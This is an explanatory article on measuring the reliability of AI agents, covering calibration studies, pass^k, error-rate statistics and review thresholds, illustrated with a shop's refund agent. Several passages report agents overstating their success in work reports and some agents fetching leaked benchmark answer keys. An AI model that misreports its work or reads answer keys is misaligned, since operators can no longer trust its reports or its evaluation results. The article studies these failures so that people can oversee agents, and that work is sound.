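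For all three models, estimates made before the agent started work distinguished successes from failures slightly better than ordinary reviews of the finished work, although the reviewers had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change reassures the reviewer. In one task, an estimator gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because the agent would need to know an exact setting in the Chromium browser. A reviewer who saw the finished change put the chance at 82%, but the change failed. However, the differences between the early estimates and the reviews are small, and with only 100 tasks they could be due to chance.

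Searching for bugs lowered the estimates and improved calibration for every model. With GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the estimates by nearly the same amount for good and bad work, so an operator could do better by rescaling the ordinary estimates instead. With the other two models, estimates fell further for bad work, but again the sample is too small to rule out chance. The search also cost more, at $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

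Agents' reports of finished work are also too positive. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that worked in business-management software and almost always reported success, whether or not it had succeeded. The software returned an error when the agent's code was faulty, but usually not when the agent broke a company policy. Similarly, the refund agent's payment system may accept a refund that the shop's rules forbid.

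*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 235 claims, or 69% of those it classified, overstated what the agent had achieved. In one case, the agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded its work to the wrong place. The test results were evidence that the code worked, but not that the agent had delivered it.

Agents often have the information they need to doubt themselves, but many seem not to use it. Wang and colleagues used Claude to analyse 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. The original error typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something the agents had seen or written contradicted the error before the final failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The 88% figure probably overstates how often agents ignore such evidence, because runs in which an agent noticed and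 corrected its error would mostly have succeeded and so wouldn't be in the sample.

### Confidence at checkpoints

An operator who wants to stop a task before it fails needs a reliable estimate of its chance of success while the agent is still working. Lin and colleagues had agents state, at every step, the probability that the whole task would succeed. Their measure, trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error, treats each step as a checkpoint, pools the estimates from all checkpoints, and computes the usual calibration error against the final results.

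Pooling estimates from different stages of a task can hide large errors. If an agent is 20 points too pessimistic early in its tasks and 20 points too optimistic later, the errors can cancel out within a bin. Lin and colleagues therefore also report the average estimate minus the actual success rate at different stages, where a positive difference means overconfidence.

| Model | Tasks | Success rate | Early gap, in points | Late gap, in points |
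|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 300 factual questions, up to 6 steps | 66% | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | The same 300 questions | 72% | +24.5 | +60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 512 household runs, up to 50 steps | 51% | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 416 household runs, up to 50 steps | 32% | +30.1 | +83.2 |

All four models were much more overconfident late in their tasks than early on. This is probably because easy tasks end early, so most runs still going near the limit are failing. The agents don't lower their estimates enough to reflect this. The late figure for Gemini is based on only 13 checkpoints, because Gemini usually finished within three steps.

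Lin and colleagues then compared stated confidence with a predictor that used only the number of steps taken so far. In the household tasks, the step count separated successes from failures much better, with an AUROC of 0.755 for Qwen3.5-9B's runs, compared with 0.533 for the model's own confidence. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 0.768 and 0.293. Because Llama's confidence scored below 0.5, it tended to be higher in runs that failed, and an operator would have done better to ignore it.

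On the factual questions, the step count was less useful because most runs were about the same length. Qwen2.5-32B's confidence ranked runs slightly better than the step count but was less well calibrated, and neither difference was statistically reliable. Gemini's confidence ranked runs clearly better but was much worse calibrated. Stated confidence therefore didn't consistently beat even this simple baseline. The evidence for long tasks comes from two small models in one simulated household, and the only leading model in the study did short tasks.

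Correcting an agent's stated confidence afterwards doesn't make it better at separating successes from failures. Lin and colleagues fitted a curve that converts Llama's stated confidence into observed success rates. This cut the calibration error from 0.650 to less than 0.001, but the corrected forecast had an AUROC of 0.498, no better than chance. It gave nearly the same probability at every checkpoint, as Agent C did when it stated 90% for every refund.

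A model's stated confidence can be much more informative at the end of a task than halfway through. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, gave five open models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, difficult research questions that required many web searches. Each model tried each question eight times and stated its confidence at every step. At the last step, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, it was about 0.60, and none of the signals based on token probabilities did better. Combining the signals didn't help either.

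Li and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call path switching. An agent often abandons one line of search and tries another, so its confidence halfway through may concern an approach it later drops. On one set of questions, 87% of runs contained at least one switch, with an average of 8.5 per run. Confidence was almost unrelated to the final result before the last switch, but the relationship grew steadily stronger afterwards.

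Confidence was more useful midway through command-line tasks, where the agent's actions change files and it switches approach less often. The halfway AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested. The refund agent is probably in between, because it can look up another order without consequences but can't easily take back a payment.

The result at the last step seems to conflict with Kaddour and colleagues' finding that reviewers of finished work could barely tell successes from failures. But Li and colleagues asked the agent that had done the work, which has good evidence for its answer if it has found a page that matches every clue. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers had to judge code without running it. The studies also used different models, so they don't show which difference matters most.

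Despite good ranking, Li and colleagues' agents were still poorly calibrated at the last step, with a calibration error of 0.34. But their confidence was good enough for deciding when to try again. With a similar number of steps, agents that restarted after finishing with low confidence answered more questions correctly than agents that paused to reconsider whenever their confidence dropped mid-task. The refund shop could use this method only if the agent stated its final confidence before paying the customer.

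### Training a separate predictor

An operator can also train a small program to predict success from a record of the agent's work. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) describes one such method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, which uses the model's token probabilities throughout the task rather than the agent's stated confidence.

The program summarises each trajectory in 48 numbers. Some describe how token probabilities change from step to step or how much they vary within a step. Others describe the first and last steps, or the length of the trajectory. A logistic regression then combines them:

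confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₈x₄₈ + b)))

Each x is one of the 48 numbers, and each w is the weight the program learns for that number from past tasks with known results. The constant b sets the general level of confidence. One version of the method drops the numbers that add little. The formula is simple enough to train on a few hundred trajectories. On one set of factual questions, it made smaller and more consistent errors than neural networks trained on the same 100 to 400 examples.

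Zhang and colleagues tested the method on eight sets of tasks, mostly factual questions, mathematics and science. The table compares the reduced version with the agent's stated confidence on three of those sets.

| Tasks | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, predictor | AUROC, stated | AUROC, predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, factual questions | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
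| GPQA, graduate-level science | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

The predictor was better on every measure, but the size of the improvement varied by measure. On Humanity's Last Exam, calibration error fell almost to zero while AUROC hardly changed. The predictor seems to have learned mainly that the agent usually fails these questions, which is useful to know but doesn't help an operator find the right answers. On GPQA, both measures improved substantially.

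The researchers also tried six models on SimpleQA, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, and the predictor helped with all of them. These models are older than the ones Kaddour and colleagues tested. The method also doesn't work with models whose providers withhold token probabilities.

A predictor trained on one kind of task may fail on another. When Zhang and colleagues trained one on SimpleQA, it worked well on HotpotQA, another set of factual questions, with a calibration error of 0.070. On GPQA, its error was 0.304, three times that of a predictor trained on GPQA itself. They also trained a general predictor on seven sets of tasks together. On GAIA, a set of harder tasks that need planning and tools, it had a lower calibration error than a predictor trained on GAIA (0.118 against 0.142), but it was worse at separating successes from failures.

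The full method also needs a finished trajectory, so it can check an answer but can't warn an operator halfway through. The refund shop could run it after the agent's fifth step, when the decision is complete but the money hasn't been sent. The shop would first need several hundred past decisions that staff had checked.

### Training the agent's own confidence

Another remedy is to change the agent itself, so that the confidence it states predicts the final result. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara did this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in the ALFWorld household. The model attempted each task six times. At every step it stated a confidence c that the attempt would succeed, and after the attempt it received a reward for each of those statements:

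reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. The average reward is highest when the model outputs the true probability of success. If an attempt has a 20% chance of success, for example, an output of 20% gives an average reward of 0.84, and an output of 90% gives 0.35. The model also received a reward for completing the task, and Hathidara tried four versions of the confidence reward with small additions to this formula.

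Calibration error over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the agent still completed about 20% of tasks. A control that rewarded the model only for completing tasks and stating its confidence in the right format brought no improvement, so the gain came from the confidence reward.

Much of that gain came from learning that success is rare. Before training, the agent's average confidence was 48%, but only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, since failed attempts contain more steps. Training lowered average confidence to between 8% and 16%. An agent that always stated 5.7% confidence would have a calibration error near zero and a Brier score of about 0.054. The trained agents' Brier scores over all steps were between 0.044 and 0.054, little better than that constant forecast.

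The clearest improvement was in the first three steps of a task, where AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. A step count can't predict success that early, because every attempt has taken the same number of steps. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that belonged to successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

Hathidara also compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, to check whether the agent had learned to recognise difficult tasks or attempts that were going wrong. In ALFWorld, training didn't reliably improve the agent's ability to tell successful attempts from failed ones, so it had mainly learned which tasks it was likely to fail. In TextWorld, a set of text-based games, the agent got better at telling attempts apart in the first few steps, but the improvement disappeared over the whole task. A larger model with 14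 billion parameters also improved in ALFWorld, but by less and on fewer test tasks.

Training the refund agent this way might therefore help it recognise a difficult claim as soon as it reads the customer's message. But the shop would still have little reason to expect a warning when the agent makes a mistake on a claim it usually gets right.

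## How many runs show that an agent is reliable?

The shop can estimate how often the refund agent errs by checking many of its decisions, even if the agent can't tell which ones are wrong. The rarer the errors are, the more decisions the shop has to check. The shop also learns less from running the agent repeatedly on a few claims than from running it on many different ones.

### One success or eight in a row

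Researchers summarise repeated runs with two measures. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Pass@k suits programming, where automatic tests can pick out the one good attempt. *τ-bench* (2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks, introduced pass^k for work in which the agent has to get it right every time. If each run of a task succeeds independently with probability p, then for that task:

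pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

The score for a whole set of tasks is the average over the tasks. The agents in this table all succeed in 90% of their runs:

| How the successes are spread | pass^2 | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 81% | 43% | Almost 100% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the other half | 82% | 58% | Almost 100% |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

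An agent with an average success rate of 90% can have a pass^8 anywhere from 43%, if every task fails equally often, to 90%, if some tasks always fail and the rest always succeed. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, therefore warn against computing pass^k from the overall average. An operator has to compute it for each task first and then average the results.

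Nobody knows p exactly. If a task succeeds in c of n runs, the standard estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. With nine successes in ten runs, 36 of the 45 possible pairs contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^2 is 80%. Squaring the observed success rate of 0.9 gives 81%, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average. The difference is much larger for pass^8, where the standard estimate is 20% and raising 0.9 to the eighth power gives 43%. Ten runs of one task can only give a pass^8 estimate of 100%, 20%, 2% or 0%, so the estimate is too coarse to be useful until it is averaged over many tasks.

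Many published scores don't allow even this calculation. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that related work often gives only pass@1, and too often from a single run. The paper used ten runs on each of 500 programming tasks. According to Milletarì and Kundu, its results show that small reported improvements can be about as large as the noise in the evaluation.

Together, the two measures can also show how an agent has improved. Milletarì and Kundu compared the open model Qwen-3.8-27b before and after extra training on the 507 business tasks from *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), with 20 runs per task. The average success rate rose in all five kinds of business, for example from 48% to 62% in banking support. But pass@20 hardly changed, while the estimates of pass^5 and pass^20 rose. The training mostly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already do and added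 few new ones. On 126 of the 507 tasks, the trained model succeeded less often than before. Some of those drops are probably due to chance, but a shop that relied on the average could miss a real decline on its own kind of claim.

### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues, the Princeton University researchers who divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, measured all four with twelve metrics:

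| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | How similar the results, types of action, order of actions and costs are across runs |
| Robustness | Success with faulty tools, changed data formats or reworded instructions, relative to normal success |
| Predictability | Calibration, AUROC and Brier score of the agent's stated confidence |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks no rule, and how much harm it does when it breaks one |

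Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents made five attempts at each of 165 general-assistant tasks from GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, so that most of the remaining variation would come from sources such as batch size. They also reworded each instruction five times, adding typos and abbreviations. In other runs, they made tool calls fail with 20% probability or changed date formats and field names. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o, an older model, checked the logs for broken rules.

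The paper scores the consistency of results on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes out of five give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because the metric is meant to be separate from accuracy. An early version of the paper used a faulty formula that gave zero to every task with mixed results. The corrected score still somewhat overstates consistency when there are only five runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would average 0.2 over five runs, although its score would approach zero over many runs.

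Agents on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* score from 0.55 to 0.87 for consistent results. A score of 0.87 implies that an agent succeeds on some runs and fails on others for roughly 14% to 20% of tasks, and 0.55 implies this for about half of tasks or more. The least accurate agent, which succeeded in only 17% of runs, still scored 0.80, mostly because it failed the same tasks every time. Agents tended to choose similar types of action on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

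Most agents coped well with faulty tools and changed formats. Reworded instructions caused more trouble, with success falling to between 76% and 96% of the normal level. The researchers find it odd that agents can handle a broken tool but not a casually typed request. They add that the faults and format changes they tested cover only part of what agents meet in real use.

Calibration has improved clearly in newer models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination has improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. Across the 15 agents, AUROC ranges from 0.54 to 0.75. The most accurate agent, with an 80% success rate, ties for the lowest AUROC, so its confidence would barely help an operator choose which work to check.

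The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier-based predictability score. It ranges from 0.69 to 0.87, while accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rapid gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability. But the two scales aren't directly comparable, because the reliability score has less room to rise. Many agents were already near the maximum for robustness, and an agent that always fails can get full marks for consistent results. The comparison of successive models on GAIA is stronger evidence. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were noticeably more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

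### Why safety has its own score

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall average because a good average can hide a rare disaster. Their safety score is:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

If an agent makes a ruinous payment, with the maximum severity of 1, in 1% of its tasks, its safety score is 0.99. If its other three scores average 0.85, including safety would raise the overall score to 0.885, even though ruinous payments at that rate ought to rule the agent out. The researchers treat safety as a separate requirement that an agent must meet whatever its other scores. Newer models broke far fewer rules on the airline tasks, but the most common violation for every model was a wrong charge or refund.

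### Wrong answer keys and leaked answers

τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks. An earlier check by other researchers found errors in 24 of them, including wrong answers in the key and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. They also compared the results with those on the full set. Accuracy rose considerably on the clean tasks, and predictability and safety improved for almost every agent. Calibration improved most, because an agent that solves a task with high confidence looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency and robustness didn't reliably improve.

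GAIA had the opposite problem, because agents could sometimes find the answers. Each task's correct answer was in a file the agent could open, and some agents went straight to websites that hosted the whole answer key. The researchers removed the answers from the files and blocked the common answer-key sites. A shop that tests its refund agent on old claims could make the same mistake by leaving the original decision in the customer's record.

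The study has other limits, most of which Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. It covers two sets of tasks with one harness for each, and the safety scores depend on an AI judge. Agents may also look more consistent at temperature zero than at the settings that make them most accurate. There are only 26 airline tasks, and running them more times can't make up for having so few.

One objection to the study is that a sufficiently capable agent will be reliable anyway, so reliability doesn't need its own measure. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for an agent that never fails, but point out that current agents are far from that on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder ones. Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that gives the same ideas every time is consistent and nearly useless. Rabanser and colleagues reply that operators can change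 the weights or leave metrics out. That is reasonable, but it makes the overall ranking less meaningful. The top agent on the tracker has better confidence scores than the runner-up but is less consistent, so an operator who cared mostly about consistency would reverse their order.

### How many faultless runs are enough?

Suppose the shop wants to show that the refund agent gets fewer than 5% of decisions wrong. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of 59 correct decisions in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. After 59 faultless decisions, the shop can therefore claim an error rate below 5% with 95% confidence. For any failure rate f, the number of faultless runs needed is:

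n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

For small f this is close to 3 / f. The costs in the table assume that a person checks each decision for $4.

| Failure rate to rule out | Faultless runs needed | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | $236 |
| 1% | 299 | $1,196 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | About $12,000 |

A test that allows no errors also rejects many good agents. An agent with a true error rate of 2%, well under the 5% limit, has only about a 30% chance of making 59 decisions without an error. The shop could allow one error, but it would then need 93 decisions instead of 59, and it would have to choose that rule before starting. If it instead extends the test after an error until the results look better, it can no longer claim 95% confidence.

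Trying several versions of the agent causes a similar problem. An agent with a 5% error rate has about a 5% chance of passing the 59-run test by luck. If the shop tests ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 39%. The shop should use new claims to retest any version it keeps.

When an agent has made some errors, the shop can compute a range for its true success rate. The Wilson interval works well even for small samples and rates near 100%:

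(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of decisions and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If the shop kept drawing new samples and computing an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

For 90 right decisions out of 100, the interval is about 83% to 94%. The agent's error rate could plausibly be as low as 6% or as high as 17%, which would make a large difference to the shop's costs. With 900 right out of 1,000, the interval narrows to 88% to 92%, so ten times as many decisions make it only about three times narrower.

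Small samples also limit how well the shop can check an agent's confidence. In the earlier example with 100 refunds, Agent B stated 99% confidence on 80 decisions and got 79 right. The interval for its true success rate on such decisions is about 93% to 99.8%. The stated 99% may be correct, but the true rate could also be 94%, which would mean six times as many errors as 99% confidence implies.

A simpler formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), fails in such cases. For 79 out of 80, its upper limit is 101%. For 80 out of 80, it gives a range of zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from about 95% to 100%. Milletarì and Kundu warn that a perfect record also gives a standard error of zero in their own estimates, which doesn't prove that the agent always succeeds.

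### An unknown agent and a bad one

The shop may want to keep a running record instead of doing a single test. Schachter compares an agent that has 8 successes and no failures with one that has 88 successes and 8 failures. A common way to estimate their success rates is to start from a uniform prior, which treats every rate between 0% and 100% as equally likely before any evidence. After s successes and f failures, the expected success rate is:

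(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

This gives an expected rate of 90% for the short record and 91% for the long one. But the true rate has a 95% probability of lying between 66% and nearly 100% for the short record, and between 84% and 96% for the long one. A shop that looked only at the expected rates would miss how much less certain the estimate from the short record is.

Subjective logic, a method developed by the computer scientist Audun Jøsang, records that difference directly. It divides each opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which always add up to 1:

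belief = s / (s + f + 2)

disbelief = f / (s + f + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (s + f + 2)

The 2 represents the weight of the prior. To get the expected success rate, the operator adds half the uncertainty to the belief. (The half is a neutral starting assumption, and an operator with a reason to expect better or worse could change it.)

| Record | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected success |
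|---|---|---|---|---|
| No runs yet | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 48 successes, 48 failures | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 50% |
| 8 successes, no failures | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 90% |
| 88 successes, 8 failures | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 91% |

An agent with no record and one that has failed half of its many runs have the same expected success rate, but the shop should respond to them differently. The new agent needs supervised work so that the shop can learn how reliable it is. Giving the other agent more supervised work would mostly confirm that it is bad at the job.

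Schachter keeps a separate record for each type of task. If an agent hasn't done a type of task for a week, the software discounts the old evidence by multiplying the success and failure counts, including the prior's, by 0.95 every day. After 30 days of this discounting, a record of 88 successes and 8 failures counts for about as much as 18 and 1. The expected success rate is still 91%, but uncertainty has risen from 0.02 to nearly 0.10.

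Some of Schachter's other choices mean that the score doesn't estimate a success rate. For example, a rejected action counts as two failures, because a wrong action does more harm than an unnecessary request for approval. An agent with 90 approvals and 10 rejections would score 81%, although people accepted 90% of its work. It would be clearer to have the score estimate the success rate and to account for the harm from errors when setting the permission.

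### What breaks the arithmetic?

All these calculations assume that the runs are independent and that the conditions stay the same. Repeated runs of one task break the first assumption if the operator counts them as different tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with widely varying success rates and 20 runs of each. The average success rate was 48%. Treating the 400 results as 400 different tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but the correct figure was 7.3, almost three times as large. The correct calculation separates two sources of variance:

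variance of the average = (variance between tasks) / M + (average variance within a task) / (M × N)

M is the number of tasks and N is the number of runs per task. Increasing N reduces only the second term. If the shop can do 400 runs and wants to know its overall error rate, it should use 400 different claims. It needs to repeat a claim only to measure how consistent the agent is. For the same reason, 299 faultless runs of one claim show that the agent handles that claim well, but they show almost nothing about how it will handle the next customer's claim.

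Failures on different claims can also share a cause. If the agent misreads the rule on gift cards, it will get many gift-card claims wrong, and a sample with no gift-card claims will make the agent look more reliable than it is.

An agent's error rate also depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose the agent gets 1% of ordinary claims wrong and 30% of gift-card claims. If gift cards make up 2% of claims during the test, the overall error rate is about 1.6%. If they make up 20% after Christmas, the rate is 6.8%, although the agent hasn't changed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, describe the same problem in earlier software. They stress that test cases have to be statistically representative of real use, and that the same program can be much more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to test a program in one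 environment and predict its reliability in a different one.

Reliability is harder to establish for agents. Classical engineering defines it as the probability of working without failure for a set time under set conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can yet apply this definition fully to agents, which may encounter web pages, tools and requests that no designer listed in advance. The definition of failure is also unclear. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning as a failure. They count it as a success when an agent notices that it lacks support for a conclusion and hands the case to a person. Under their definition, a refund agent that pays the right amount without checking the delivery record has failed.

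Schachter's system had this problem with approvals. It recorded a success whenever the user approved a draft, so agents gained autonomy even when the user had rewritten their drafts before approving them. Schachter then measured how much of each draft the user had changed, and counted a draft as half a failure if the user had rewritten more than 70% of it. Schachter calls this the most useful single feature in the system.

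A record describes only one version of an agent, so Schachter's software automatically raises the uncertainty when the underlying model changes. Littlewood and Strigini note that an attempt to fix one fault may introduce another, and that the only way to gain confidence in the fix seems to be to run the program for a long time without seeing a new failure. If the refund agent makes an error on its 58th decision and the shop rewrites its instructions, a slightly different agent made the 57 correct decisions before the error.

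### Failures too rare to test for

Civil aircraft have a much stricter requirement than any refund agent, often stated as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini asked whether testing could ever show that software meets it. They assumed that the software fails at a constant, unknown rate and that the observer knows nothing about that rate beforehand. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is:

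t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has even odds of running for another 1,000. It would have to run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failure to have even odds of running for another billion. The same reasoning applies to separate decisions. With a uniform prior, an agent that has handled 299 refunds without error has only just over a 50% chance of handling the next 299 without error.

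Finding and fixing faults has diminishing returns. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the estimated average time between failures rose less than fourfold while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so the remaining faults rarely cause failures, and removing one improves the program only slightly. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

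Someone who already has strong reasons to trust the software can accept less testing, and Littlewood and Strigini examine what those reasons could be. A developer's good record helps only a little. If the developer's last ten systems all met the requirement, the expected chance that the next one will is 11/12, or about 92%. Having separate teams write several versions helps less than it seems, because the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. A mathematical proof covers a formal description of the program, which may not match the world in which the program runs. Combining these kinds of evidence supports a stronger claim, but Littlewood and Strigini judge that it would still be too weak for the strictest requirements.

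Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, disagree with engineers who concluded from the argument that numerical targets for software are pointless, and with others who used it to defend certifying software by good practice alone. They still think probability is the natural way to argue about uncertain claims, and they consider it useful when the calculation shows that confidence in a system is weak. They also deny having set a universal limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing somebody can afford.

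Faster computers have raised the limit by making very long simulated tests practical. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the simulation and whatever judges the results are then open to doubt. Agents have the same problem. A shop could run its agent on millions of simulated claims, but the simulated customers might be easier to deal with than real ones, and nobody could check millions of decisions by hand. Even a small answer key can be too unreliable to establish a failure rate of 1%, as in τ-bench, where 24 of the 50 airline tasks had errors.

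Testing is therefore practical for the refund agent's ordinary mistakes, where the shop can check a few hundred or a few thousand decisions. It isn't practical for an error that must happen less than once in ten million decisions, such as refunding $45,000 for a $45 pair of shoes, because the shop would need about 30 million runs without that error to show that it is rare enough. A payment system that rejects any refund above $50 prevents the error without any testing of the agent.

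## When is an agent reliable enough to act alone?

The $50 cap prevents large payments, but the shop still has to decide which smaller claims its staff should check. The decision depends on how often the agent makes errors, what an error costs, what a check costs and how many errors the staff would catch.

### When does a review pay for itself?

Each review costs $4 and each wrong decision costs $80. If the agent has a probability p of being wrong about a claim, and the reviewer catches every error, a review saves $80 × p on average. It is worth doing when that saving exceeds its cost:

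80 × p > 4, or p > 5%

The agent should therefore act alone when it has at least a 95% chance of being right. This applies Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Chow studied machines that sort patterns into classes and can reject an item instead of guessing. As Lin and colleagues state the rule, the machine should answer only if its best answer has at least a 1 − λ probability of being right, where λ is the cost of rejecting an item divided by the cost of an error. For the shop, λ is 4/80, or 0.05.

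Agent B's 100 refund decisions show how much the rule can save. The agent made one error in the 80 high-confidence decisions and nine in the 20 low-confidence ones.

| What staff review | Total cost if they catch every error | Total cost if they catch half |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $800 | $800 |
| All 100 decisions | $400 | $800 |
| The 20 low-confidence decisions | $160 | $520 |

If reviewers catch every error they see, checking only Agent B's 20 low-confidence decisions costs $160, made up of $80 for the reviews and $80 for the one error outside those 20. Agents A and C also made ten errors, but their confidence never varied. Reviewing 20 of their decisions would cost $720 on average, including missed errors, so with either of them the shop does best to review everything, for $400. Agent B is no more accurate, but its better discrimination saves $240 per 100 refunds.

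Calibration matters too, because the rule compares confidence with a fixed threshold. Agent A always stated 95%, exactly the threshold. A shop that trusted that figure would expect to gain nothing from reviews, so it could skip them and pay $800. Agent C always stated 90%, its true success rate, so the shop would review everything and pay $400.

Reviewers who catch only half the errors make a full review as expensive as no review. They may also spoil decisions that were right. Let r be the share of wrong decisions that reviewers correct, and d the share of right decisions that they wrongly overturn. A review is then worth its cost when:

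r × p − d × (1 − p) > 4 / 80

If reviewers correct half the errors and leave correct decisions alone, the threshold rises from 5% to 10%. If they also overturn 2% of correct decisions, it rises to 13.5%. The shop would then lose money by reviewing all of Agent B's decisions, but reviewing the 20 doubtful claims would still save money.

The claims an agent is least confident about aren't always the best ones to review. Lin and colleagues describe a method called learning to defer, in which a system hands over a case only if another decision-maker's expected loss, plus the cost of asking, is lower than its own. Suppose the refund agent is 60% confident about whether a photograph shows genuine damage, and staff can't tell either. Reviewing that claim wastes $4. Staff may add more by reviewing a claim on which the agent is 90% confident, if they know the customer.

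### Why use the lower end of the interval?

Agent B's high-confidence decisions don't yet qualify to go through without review. It got 79 of 80 right, an error rate of 1.25%, but the lower end of the interval for its accuracy is about 93%, so the true error rate could be nearly 7%. Under the same calculation, these decisions would qualify with 109 right out of 110, or with 73 out of 73.

A shop that cared only about the average cost of the next decision could reasonably use the expected error rate instead. Starting from a uniform prior, that rate is 2.4% after 79 successes and one failure, comfortably under the threshold. The reason to use the lower end is that stopping review too early can lose more money than continuing it too long. If the true error rate is 1.25%, each unnecessary review wastes about $3, so 30 more reviews waste about $90. If the true rate is nearly 7%, each unreviewed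 decision costs about $1.40 more than a review would have, and the shop loses more than $90 after about 65 decisions. Because staff have stopped checking these claims, they are no longer collecting the evidence that would show the mistake.

Chow's rule also assumes that the probabilities are known, but *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that they rarely are in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. The shop could set one threshold for approvals and another for refusals, which would help if the agent were overconfident mainly when it refuses.

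### What the threshold leaves out

The 5% figure assumes an average loss of $80, but some errors cost far more. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a more general form of Chow's rule, in which the system rejects a case when its expected loss reaches the cost of rejecting it. For a claim where a mistake would cost $400, the threshold falls to 1%. For a $45,000 mistake, it falls to about one in 11,000, and the shop would need about 34,000 faultless runs to show that the agent meets it. Averages are also a poor guide to losses this large, because a small shop could spread 562 ordinary errors over years but might not survive a single mistake that costs the same amount. This is another reason to keep a fixed cap outside the calculation.

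Some actions are harder to undo than others. Lin and colleagues compare opening the wrong file with emailing the wrong person. Two tasks may be equally likely to fail, but stepping in helps only while somebody can still prevent or repair the harm. For the refund agent, a review therefore belongs just before the payment step.

Stepping in can also make things worse. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic model to predict during a task whether an agent would fail. The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks it hadn't seen, far better than the agents' own mid-task confidence in most studies. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning for the agent to read.

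On 100 factual questions, these interventions didn't raise the success rate of any of the three agents tested. GLM-4.7 was at best unchanged, Qwen-3-8B lost at least two percentage points, and MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 64% to 38.5% even with the least harmful version. The warnings and reversals disrupted attempts that would have succeeded, and the agent rarely recovered those that would have failed. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even perfect failure prediction would have gained only four to eight points.

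Their condition for a useful intervention is the shop's formula with the cost of the review set to zero:

p > d / (r + d)

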